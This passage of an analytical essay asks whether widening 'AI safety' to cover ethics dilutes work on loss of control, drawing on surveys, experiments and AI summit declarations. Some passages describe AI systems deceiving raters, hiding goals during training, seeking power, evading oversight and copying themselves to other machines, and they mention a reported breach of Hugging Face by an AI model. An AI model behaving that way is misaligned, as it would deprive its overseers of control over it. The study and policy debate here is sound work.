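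This is good evidence that the word "safety" has lost precision. It is much weaker evidence about funding, because Fearnley and Habli say that a field's boundaries influence how funders spend, but they do not measure any change in spending. Their examples also show what people include under "safety" but not how often people use each meaning.

### Whose starting point is right?

This analysis gives catastrophic-risk researchers little support, because loss of control is one of the additions to the meaning of safety. To an engineer who has spent thirty years preventing railway accidents, these researchers are among the people diluting the term. Fearnley and Habli quote a similar complaint from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who think the attention to existential risk may have overshadowed decades of engineering work on reliable systems.

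The classification is partly unfair, though. An AI system that killed everyone would harm human health, so a safety engineer of the 1970s would have called it unsafe. The cause (a machine with aims of its own) and the lack of past accidents to study are new. Fearnley and Habli's classification is more justified for outcomes in which people stay healthy but lose their say over the future, because the older definition did not cover that loss.

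The rival histories start in different places:

| Account | What safety meant first | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger | Preventing human extinction | Car crashes, then bias and other everyday harms |
| Nelson | Many kinds of harm from algorithms | Britain's narrower focus on future systems |
| Fearnley and Habli | Preventing injury and damage to property or the environment | Injustice, existential risk and milder psychological harm |

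Krueger and Nelson disagree mainly because they describe different groups of people. Albergotti's reporting supports Krueger on the phrase "AI safety" itself. He writes that for most of the previous decade, a small group worried about catastrophe used the phrase informally, and researchers on bias and surveillance thought of themselves as working in separate fields. Nelson has a better case on the safety of algorithms, whatever it was called, and on American policy at the time.

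Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the best conception of the field draws no sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. That seems reasonable as a definition, but it doesn't determine how the field should divide its resources. A broad field can still reserve some for catastrophic risks, just as hospitals treat broken wrists and still keep some beds for cardiac patients.

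When deciding how to spend money, it makes more sense to ask what the funder intended it for. If the trustees of the imaginary fund gave $10 million because they feared loss of control, spending it on better image generators would go against their purpose, regardless of how engineers used the word "safety" fifty years ago. If a parliament funded an institute with a broad mandate, its director would be just as wrong to spend all the money on extinction risk.

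### The arithmetic of a merger

Work on loss of control can grow even as its share of the field shrinks. Suppose 60 of a field's 100 researchers study loss of control, and a merger then expands the field to 250 researchers. If 30% of them study loss of control, that is 75 people, so the work has grown although its share has halved. If only 20% do, that is 50 people, and the work has shrunk.

In general, the number of people who study loss of control is

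L = s × N,

where s is their share of the field and N is the field's total size. A merger reduces L only if the share falls by a larger factor than the total grows. Here the total grew by a factor of 2.5, so the break-even share is 60% ÷ 2.5, or 24%.

The share would also fall from 60% to 24% if 150 ethics researchers joined the field and nobody changed what they worked on. The same 60 people would carry on with the same projects. A falling share is therefore poor evidence of dilution unless the total is also known.

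The comparison with the past can also mislead, because the field might have grown without a merger. If it would have reached 150 researchers on its own and kept its old priorities, 90 of them would be studying loss of control. The merger would then have raised the number from 60 to 75 but left it 15 lower than it would have been otherwise.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the risk of an AI takeover is getting more attention but remains much more neglected than it should be. The paper covers a wider set of "grand challenges" and does not discuss takeover in depth because others have already done so. That is sensible for one paper, but if most newcomers reasoned the same way, takeover's share of attention would fall without anyone having decided that the problem was less important.

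The model also treats all researchers as interchangeable. The 75 might include people who had merely added "loss of control" to the titles of their old projects, and 50 experienced researchers with access to the best models could well achieve more than they would. And if the merged field took eight years to reach 250 people but the danger arrived in five, most of the extra researchers would come too late.

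Some resources can't grow. A minister who has an hour for AI will still have only an hour after the two fields merge, and a company that allows two weeks for tests before a launch may not add a third. When the total is fixed, a smaller share for loss of control means less time for it. Dilution therefore threatens officials' attention and testing time more than it threatens the number of researchers. Public concern might also be fixed, but survey experiments can test that directly.

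### Losing control through institutions

The calculation so far assumes agreement about who studies loss of control. Most people would not count an economist who studies wages or a lawyer who studies automated welfare decisions. The strongest reply to the fear of dilution is that perhaps both should count, because humans could lose control through their institutions even if no machine seizes it.

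In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses "decisive" for the usual story, in which a superintelligent system abruptly wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In her "accumulative" alternative, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society could have survived any one of these problems, but each makes the others worse.

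Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Her answer shows that a collapse could spread around the world, but not that it would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be. She accepts that the hypothesis needs further work, including computer simulations. It is still a thought experiment, as is the best-known decisive scenario, in which a machine told to make paperclips destroys humanity to make more of them.

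Her scenario also ends with nobody in control, rather than with machines in control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) addresses loss of control more directly. Krueger, who complains about the dilution of "AI safety", is a co-author, and so has also helped to make the main argument for studying institutions.

They begin with why economies and governments serve people even moderately well. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also depend on their work. A hospital needs a nurse and pays her, so she can buy coffee, and thousands of growers, drivers and shopkeepers supply it because customers like her have money. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has long gone to labour.

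Now suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost every job:

1. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that do not, so even reluctant managers hand over more decisions.
2. Wages fall as a share of income. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, households have less to spend, and businesses pay less attention to what they want.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits instead of taxes on people's work, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens.
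4. The companies that gain from all this use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse.

In the milder version, people stay fairly rich but no longer have much say in what the economy is for. In the harsher one, they can't afford land or energy because machines use both more productively. Neither version requires a machine to disobey anyone. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is "not sufficient", and add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process.

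If they are right, some ethics researchers already study loss of control under another name. Someone who investigates how warehouse software weakens unions, or how a welfare office handed its decisions to a program that claimants can't challenge, is studying an early stage of the same process. In the invented merger with a 20% share, 50 people study loss of control in the usual sense. If 30 of the other 200 study how people lose control of institutions, the total is 80, and the merger has increased the amount of work on loss of control.

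But this way of counting is easy to abuse. A study of whether an image generator draws enough female mechanics may be worth doing, but it doesn't show whether people can still direct their institutions. If the fund counted every study of AI and society as research on loss of control, it would report progress it hadn't made. A stricter rule would count only work that could help people keep or regain the power to direct, correct or stop the systems that matter.

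Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that either scenario would unfold so smoothly. He objects that both assume feedback loops that only make things worse and a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in reality people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. He borrows an image from a historian of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

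The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Their argument also implies that resistance gets weaker with time. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it would work much better when AI had replaced a tenth of the workforce than when it had replaced nine tenths. Jedlička's objection is therefore much stronger if opposition forms early.

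### The case for separate work on sudden takeover

A catastrophic-risk researcher can accept that gradual disempowerment is possible and still worry that focusing on it will distract people from the risk of a machine seizing power quickly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises one account of how current methods could produce such a machine. Developers train models partly on human ratings. A model that understands its situation might learn to exploit the raters' mistakes, develop goals nobody intended and seek power to achieve them. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it could hide those goals even during training.

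Eighty researchers who study institutions can't replace 60 who study deceptive models, even if both groups study loss of control, because the two problems have different causes and need different remedies. A perfect lie detector for AI models would expose hidden goals but would not help people whose work no longer has any value, who would need remedies such as better employment law. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate path with no single culprit or defining event, and argues that managing it depends largely on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

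*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, guesses that the gradual risks are ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss, since well-aligned systems might be wiser than selfish and badly informed humans. Its more persuasive point is that people may be able to respond to gradual problems as they appear, whereas by the time a takeover is apparent it may be too late. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the gradual danger more seriously but also warns that other things could go wrong "earlier, faster and more dramatically".

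The factor of ten is only a guess, and the number of people working on a problem should depend on more than how likely it is. If hardly anyone studies gradual disempowerment, one more researcher might achieve more there than in a crowded field. The point about timing also holds only if people keep the power to respond, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. Still, timing is a good reason to treat sudden takeover as more urgent, because people can at least argue about what to do as wages gradually fall.

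Both accounts still treat takeover as a concern. Kasirzadeh wants central, international oversight of the most advanced systems as well as a network of bodies to monitor smaller harms. Kulveit and colleagues present gradual disempowerment as an addition to the abrupt scenarios that have motivated most research so far. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, someone replying from the authors' side admitted that the paper says little about how the two dangers are related, and added that it is interesting partly because gradual disempowerment could make a takeover more likely.

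*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one such link, in which pressure from society and the market leads developers to rush releases, which makes misalignment worse. Staffing could be another link, because a company that has let AI run its servers and security for years may have nobody left who would notice a model copying itself to another machine.

The danger of neglect comes more from how institutions might use these accounts. Kasirzadeh asks for "equal attention" to how social risks compound. If a field has 60 researchers, all studying sudden takeover, an even split would leave 30 on takeover. Keeping all 60 there would require another 60 to study social risks. A fund that reported a single spending figure for "loss of control", covering both problems, could move half its takeover funding to social risks without changing that figure.

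## Whether concern about one kind of AI harm reduces concern about another

People who fear that research on social risks will take resources from research on sudden takeover assume that one concern can gain attention and money only at the expense of another. Many ethics researchers assume the same when they make the distraction argument, that talk of existential risk draws attention and money away from the harms AI already causes. Both complaints are much weaker if the assumption is false, but if it is true, each community has a reason to keep its work separate from the other's.

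### The distraction argument

The argument that fears of future AI catastrophe distract from present harms became popular in 2023, after two widely publicised open letters warned about advanced AI. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a June 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords has also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

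Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out as premises and a conclusion the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Such talk supposedly does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, letting companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws about future systems.

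They find the first effect unproven. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future harms. Executives signed the best-known statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and campaigners. One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which published one of the open letters, so the team isn't neutral. Their point about ChatGPT is still good. Their point about investment is weaker, because the extra money may not be spent on work on harms at all.

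This form of the argument can hold even if nobody worries less about present harms. A legislator might care about biased hiring software as much as ever and still spend the month on a bill about superintelligence because executives came to discuss it. Companies can also use the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI. The argument includes a claim about what people worry about and a claim about who sets the agenda, and most of the experimental evidence is about the first.

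### The finite pool of worry

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes what psychologists call the "finite pool of worry", the view that people have limited emotional resources and that worry about one threat may therefore reduce worry about another.

The pandemic let researchers test this on climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed. It cites some evidence that worry about the climate, online discussion of it and attention to climate news fell during the pandemic, and other research in which worry fell during armed conflicts.

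Some of these results are easier to reconcile if a problem can lose attention without people worrying less about it. Newspapers have limited front-page space, so a pandemic can displace climate coverage while readers remain just as worried about the climate. If the same is true of AI, surveys could show that concern about one harm doesn't reduce concern about another, even while legislators and journalists neglect one of them.

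*Credible Threat* found that people who saw a greater threat from the coronavirus or climate change also gave more support to government spending on research to reduce that threat. But survey respondents can support spending on both without having to find the money, which a government must do.

### Three experiments on headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested whether worry about one kind of AI harm reduces worry about another, in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, but paid participants may differ from the general public in other ways.

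Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

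In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up a harm's probability with its severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

The June participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The changes below are the estimated effects of reading the existential headlines.

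| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
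| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, a few will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, although only the February increase is clearly more than chance. But one fell by 0.42 in May, just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. If that drop is real, people who had read about extinction thought bias or misinformation would matter a little less.

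The June experiment did not reproduce the drop. Its unadjusted p-value for impact was 0.45, which implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely in that sample. The June experiment wasn't an exact repeat, because half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American.

The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi summarise in the text as no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. This fits the results better than the title does.

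The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. On a rating scale, people can report more concern about everything at once. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some questions that come closer to making people set priorities, including how they would rank outcomes by impact and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

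When the study appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, said he had been wrong to argue that concern about one kind of AI harm distracts from another, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought events had not borne out this fear for individuals' opinions or for the coalitions that try to influence policy. In his view, the two camps had often benefited from each other's work even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

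### The opposite effect

To support the dilution worry, a study would have to find that reading about bias and misinformation makes people less concerned about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi have the data to check this, because the group that read about immediate harms also rated existential risks. Their article shows those ratings in a chart, but its text discusses the effects of existential headlines and doesn't estimate the effect of reading about immediate harms. The article's main finding is therefore not evidence for or against dilution.

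The effect may not be the same in both directions. A story about extinction describes AI as extremely powerful, which could make every other harm seem more plausible, and the February ratings fit that explanation. A story about a hiring program that penalises carers describes AI as crude and badly designed. Some readers might conclude that technology this crude could never take over the world, while others might conclude that companies can't be trusted with anything more powerful. These reactions could cancel out in the average.

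*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of the audience at a Harvard book event, taken before and after a discussion of extinction risk. Researchers asked how likely people thought such a catastrophe was and how high a priority preventing it should be. To study dilution, it would be equally useful to ask the same questions about extinction before and after a talk on biased lending or workplace surveillance.

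### Which warnings make people act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would motivate people to sign a petition or contact their local representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

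Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk slightly higher, at fourth of the six.

The team works for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, all of which have an interest in public campaigns. They say early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they aren't trying to belittle extinction. They want campaigners to use everyday concerns to build demand for regulation that would also reduce the most severe risks.

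The result is weak evidence for or against crowding out, because the method makes people choose between messages. A person who finds all 18 messages alarming still has to call one of every four the least compelling, so a theme can come last even if it worries them a great deal. The test also didn't measure whether a message about children changes how someone feels about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why existential risk ranked low: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to relate to a danger outside their experience. The first looks the weakest. In focus groups on the children theme, participants kept returning to teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, yet that theme was among the most persuasive. Familiarity explains the ranking better, since nearly everyone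 knows a child or someone with a job.

They also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until stories about these suicides became prominent in August 2025. So a present harm may have interested people in regulation when warnings of extinction had not. But a parent who phones her representative about a chatbot probably wants a law about chatbots and children. If legislators pass that law and consider the subject closed, the campaign will have succeeded without helping anyone keep control of advanced AI. Neither the searches nor the message test can show whether people who support rules about chatbots and children will also support rules for controlling advanced AI.

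The consultancy Engagious has since tested a message that tries to make that connection. In its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most successful case for safety guardrails started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's model, and ended with possible catastrophes. Engagious reports that this message worked with conservative and liberal men and women. Because these were focus groups, the results can't show how common such reactions are. They also don't show whether hearing about current problems first made people take the possible catastrophes more seriously.

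### What people already worry about

General concern about AI has grown, so the total amount of concern isn't fixed over several years. In the surveys behind Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was again 52% in June 2026. The question covers AI in general, so concern about one harm could still have replaced concern about another.

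More people worry about present and near-term harms than about catastrophic risk. Job loss was the leading fear in a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. AI researchers may have similar priorities. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of them said existential risk worried them most, based on written answers that a research team sorted into categories.

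Such figures depend heavily on how many worries a person may name. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), while dangerous capabilities had 21.6%. The experts' severity ratings gave a somewhat different order, with overreliance on AI and its unsafe use eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity.

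An institution with a broad mandate that simply followed public opinion would therefore spend most of its money on jobs, children and misinformation, even if nobody had become less afraid of losing control of AI.

### Attention and money after the warnings of 2023

The open letters of 2023 gave existential risk a burst of publicity, and in the following months Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose. After controlling for general interest in AI, searches about existential risk were associated with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and slightly less interest in "copyright". Most of the other relationships were too weak to distinguish from zero. This evidence is weak, because news events can drive several kinds of search at once and most people who look up copyright aren't thinking about AI.

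Funding for ethics organisations did not collapse either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's annual support for the research institute that Gebru founded rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, but did not say over how many years.

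Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these grants may have been under way before the letters appeared. The increases also don't show what the groups would have received if the news hadn't covered extinction. But they make it hard to believe the most dramatic version of the distraction argument, in which donors quickly abandon work on present harms.

However, these grants may be a poor guide to what would happen in a merged field. The two sides have largely separate donors, so a grant to one takes little from the other. A joint programme would fund both from a single budget, so either side could crowd out much of the other's funding, even though there was no crowding out in 2023.

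### Why opinion surveys can't settle the question

Someone filling in a survey can raise every rating from six to eight, but a parliamentary committee with a fixed number of hearings must cut hearings on one subject to add them on another. Suppose it holds 20 hearings a year, including four on AI, all about present harms. After warnings about loss of control, it decides to hold three hearings on that risk. If it increases its AI hearings to seven, all four hearings on present harms remain, and there are three fewer on subjects such as transport or farming. If it allows only one extra AI hearing, the number on present harms drops from four to two. In either case, members might give the same survey answers about how much each danger worries them.

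With P for hearings on present harms, C for hearings on catastrophic harms and T for all hearings on AI, and leaving aside hearings that cover both,

change in P = change in T − change in C.

Distraction occurs when concern about catastrophic risk grows by more than total concern about AI harms, which leaves less concern for present harms. Dilution occurs when growing concern about present harms reduces concern about catastrophic risk in the same way. In both cases, as in a merger, a large enough increase in total concern prevents the loss.

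*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, similarly accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible, which could happen even if the public remained worried about them.

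An experiment could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning grant reviewers or legislative staff to read a briefing on extinction, on present harms or on something unrelated to AI. Each person would then divide $10 million among projects on loss of control, projects on present harms and projects outside AI. The briefing on extinction would test for distraction, and the briefing on present harms would test for dilution. Including projects outside AI would show whether a briefing increased the total given to AI projects. Participants would have more reason to take the choices seriously if a foundation agreed to fund some of them.

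Finding enough participants would be difficult. If reviewers' allocations have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, reliably detecting a shift of five points takes about 250 people in each group. Few foundations have that many reviewers, so several would have to cooperate.

Researchers could also compare the attention each kind of AI harm received before and after real events. Reports of teenage suicides in August 2025 suddenly drew attention to a present harm, and the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 suddenly drew attention to AI systems that escape their limits. For each event, researchers could count the committee hours, parliamentary questions and regulators' staff hours spent on every kind of AI harm in the year before and the year after. If hours on loss of control fell after August 2025 while hours on children and chatbots rose, catastrophic-risk researchers would have some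 evidence of dilution. Ethics researchers could use the same count for July 2026 to test for distraction.

Among funders, the best test would be to study a foundation that widened an existing programme on a known date. Researchers could track how much money it granted for work on loss of control and compare this with grants from similar foundations that kept a narrow programme. They would also need to read the proposals to check whether applicants had only relabelled old projects.

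## What happened when governments widened or narrowed AI safety

Several governments have changed what they mean by AI safety in dated public documents, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. If a wider meaning dilutes work on loss of control, official texts should mention that subject less as they add jobs, bias and inequality. If officials regard ethics research as optional, its subjects should be the first they drop when the meaning narrows again. The comparison is rough because governments rarely change one thing at a time, and because a declaration records what ministers would sign, which may have little to do with what they fund.

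### Four summits

A week before Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper with sections on societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The paper came close to joining AI ethics with catastrophic-risk research. Officials wrote that discrimination by a model can be seen as "a kind of alignment problem", since the system does something its developers did not intend, and they called for investment in both alignment and ethics research. They also described two ways control could be lost. AI systems might act to increase their own influence, or people might hand over important decisions because the systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking control back is no longer practical. The second is close to what Kulveit and colleagues later called gradual disempowerment.

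The summit itself had a narrower agenda. In *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the organisers chose misuse and loss of control as its main subjects and pointed out that bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe already worked on other harms. They said they did not mean to minimise misinformation and other wider risks. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts told the prime minister in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

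In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union first listed fairness, bias mitigation and privacy among the issues that need attention. They then warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of serious, even catastrophic, harm. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one participant graded the wording "maybe B+", noting that it stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover.

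The Seoul summit of May 2024 had a broader agenda, with innovation and inclusivity as priorities alongside safety. Ministers added energy use, workers' skills and the digital divide between countries. Yet in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) they were more specific about loss of control than their colleagues had been at Bletchley. They recognised that models could pose severe risks by evading human oversight, whether by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to work out, before the next summit, the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards. So the first time the agenda widened, loss of control gained ground. (China had signed at Bletchley but not this statement, which may have made stronger wording easier to agree.)

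The Paris summit in February 2025 is the best example of what catastrophic-risk researchers fear. *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) doesn't mention loss of control, either in the text the Council of the EU circulated three days before the meeting or in the version governments signed. The thresholds promised in Seoul are also missing. Governments praised the earlier summits' progress on safety, then committed to continuing work on "information integrity" and transparency.

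| Summit | Loss of control | Subjects close to ethics research |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Unintended issues of control" could create substantial risks | Human rights, fairness, bias, privacy, accountability |
| Seoul, 2024 | Models that evade oversight or replicate themselves could pose severe risks | Human rights, privacy, accountability, vulnerable groups, workers' skills |
| Paris, 2025 | No mention | Human rights, gender equality, jobs, energy, market concentration |
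| New Delhi, 2026 | No mention | Access, skills and energy efficiency, but no mention of rights, bias or privacy |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. Campaigners had said the same about Bletchley, but for the opposite reason. The British government refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because it thought the text did not deal adequately with national security. Krishnamurthy (2025) also wrote in her report on the *AI Action Summit* that discussions of AI risks were sidelined.

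Others regarded the wider agenda as a correction. The Paris summit came closer than Bletchley to what the 2023 letter had demanded, at least on paper, because it treated jobs and rights as central. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, later wrote that for his country and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. A safety threshold is of little use to a government that can't afford the computing power or train the inspectors to test it.

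The New Delhi summit of February 2026 weakens the dilution argument. Its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) is supported by two international organisations and 87 countries, including the United States, Britain and China. It doesn't contain the words "risk", "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "human rights". The closest passage is on secure and trustworthy AI, where the signatories recognise the importance of security and of industry-led voluntary measures. The Council of the EU received an almost identical draft nine days earlier, so nobody removed stronger language at the last minute.

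At India's AI Impact Summit, adoption, investment and access to the technology displaced both bias and loss of control, which suggests that concern about bias had not crowded out concern about loss of control. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes a gathering of heads of state and technology executives that ended with a "$200 billion boost". A host hoping to attract investment on that scale has an obvious reason to talk about opportunities.

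Each summit also had a different main host, with its own priorities and guest list, so comparing the four declarations can't separate the effect of a wider agenda from that of who wrote it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, now in its second full edition. Its editions are easier to compare because Yoshua Bengio has chaired the review throughout.

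The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had a section on loss of control. It recorded broad agreement among experts that existing systems posed no significant risk of this kind, and sharp disagreement about future systems. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept the section even though it also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It reported modest progress since the interim version towards the capabilities an AI system would need to undermine human control.

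The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the issues that only the earlier edition covered. The report kept loss of control, which, judging by the contents page, has the longest section of any single risk, at about eight pages. But it also kept labour markets (roughly five pages) and human autonomy (roughly seven).

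The narrowing removed harms that are well documented in older systems, much as OpenAI's requirement that a risk be "net new" does, but it kept some of what ethics researchers study. The writers said they narrowed the scope because uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and a new United Nations scientific panel would consider broader concerns. This is a sensible division of labour if the panel does the work and governments read it. Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the 2023 call for a sociotechnical approach, was a senior adviser to the narrower edition, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh was one of its writers. Their participation may have helped keep the remaining social subjects in, although nothing published about the process shows who argued for what.

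### Britain drops bias and keeps loss of control

When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, ministers wanted it to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. Its initial priorities for testing were capabilities that could be used for good or harm, the security of AI systems, societal impacts and loss of control.

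On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

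Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described a significant departure from the original mandate. Hogarth could be right about what most of the staff had been doing, but the remit did change, because societal impacts had been one of the four priorities. It may have changed less than some reports suggested. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would also stop focusing on disinformation, but the government's announcement did not mention this.

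Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that he was deeply concerned about the exclusion of bias (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute objected instead to the closer partnership with the military in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It argued that putting frontier models into defence systems creates security risks of its own because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack, a criticism that a catastrophic-risk researcher could easily share.

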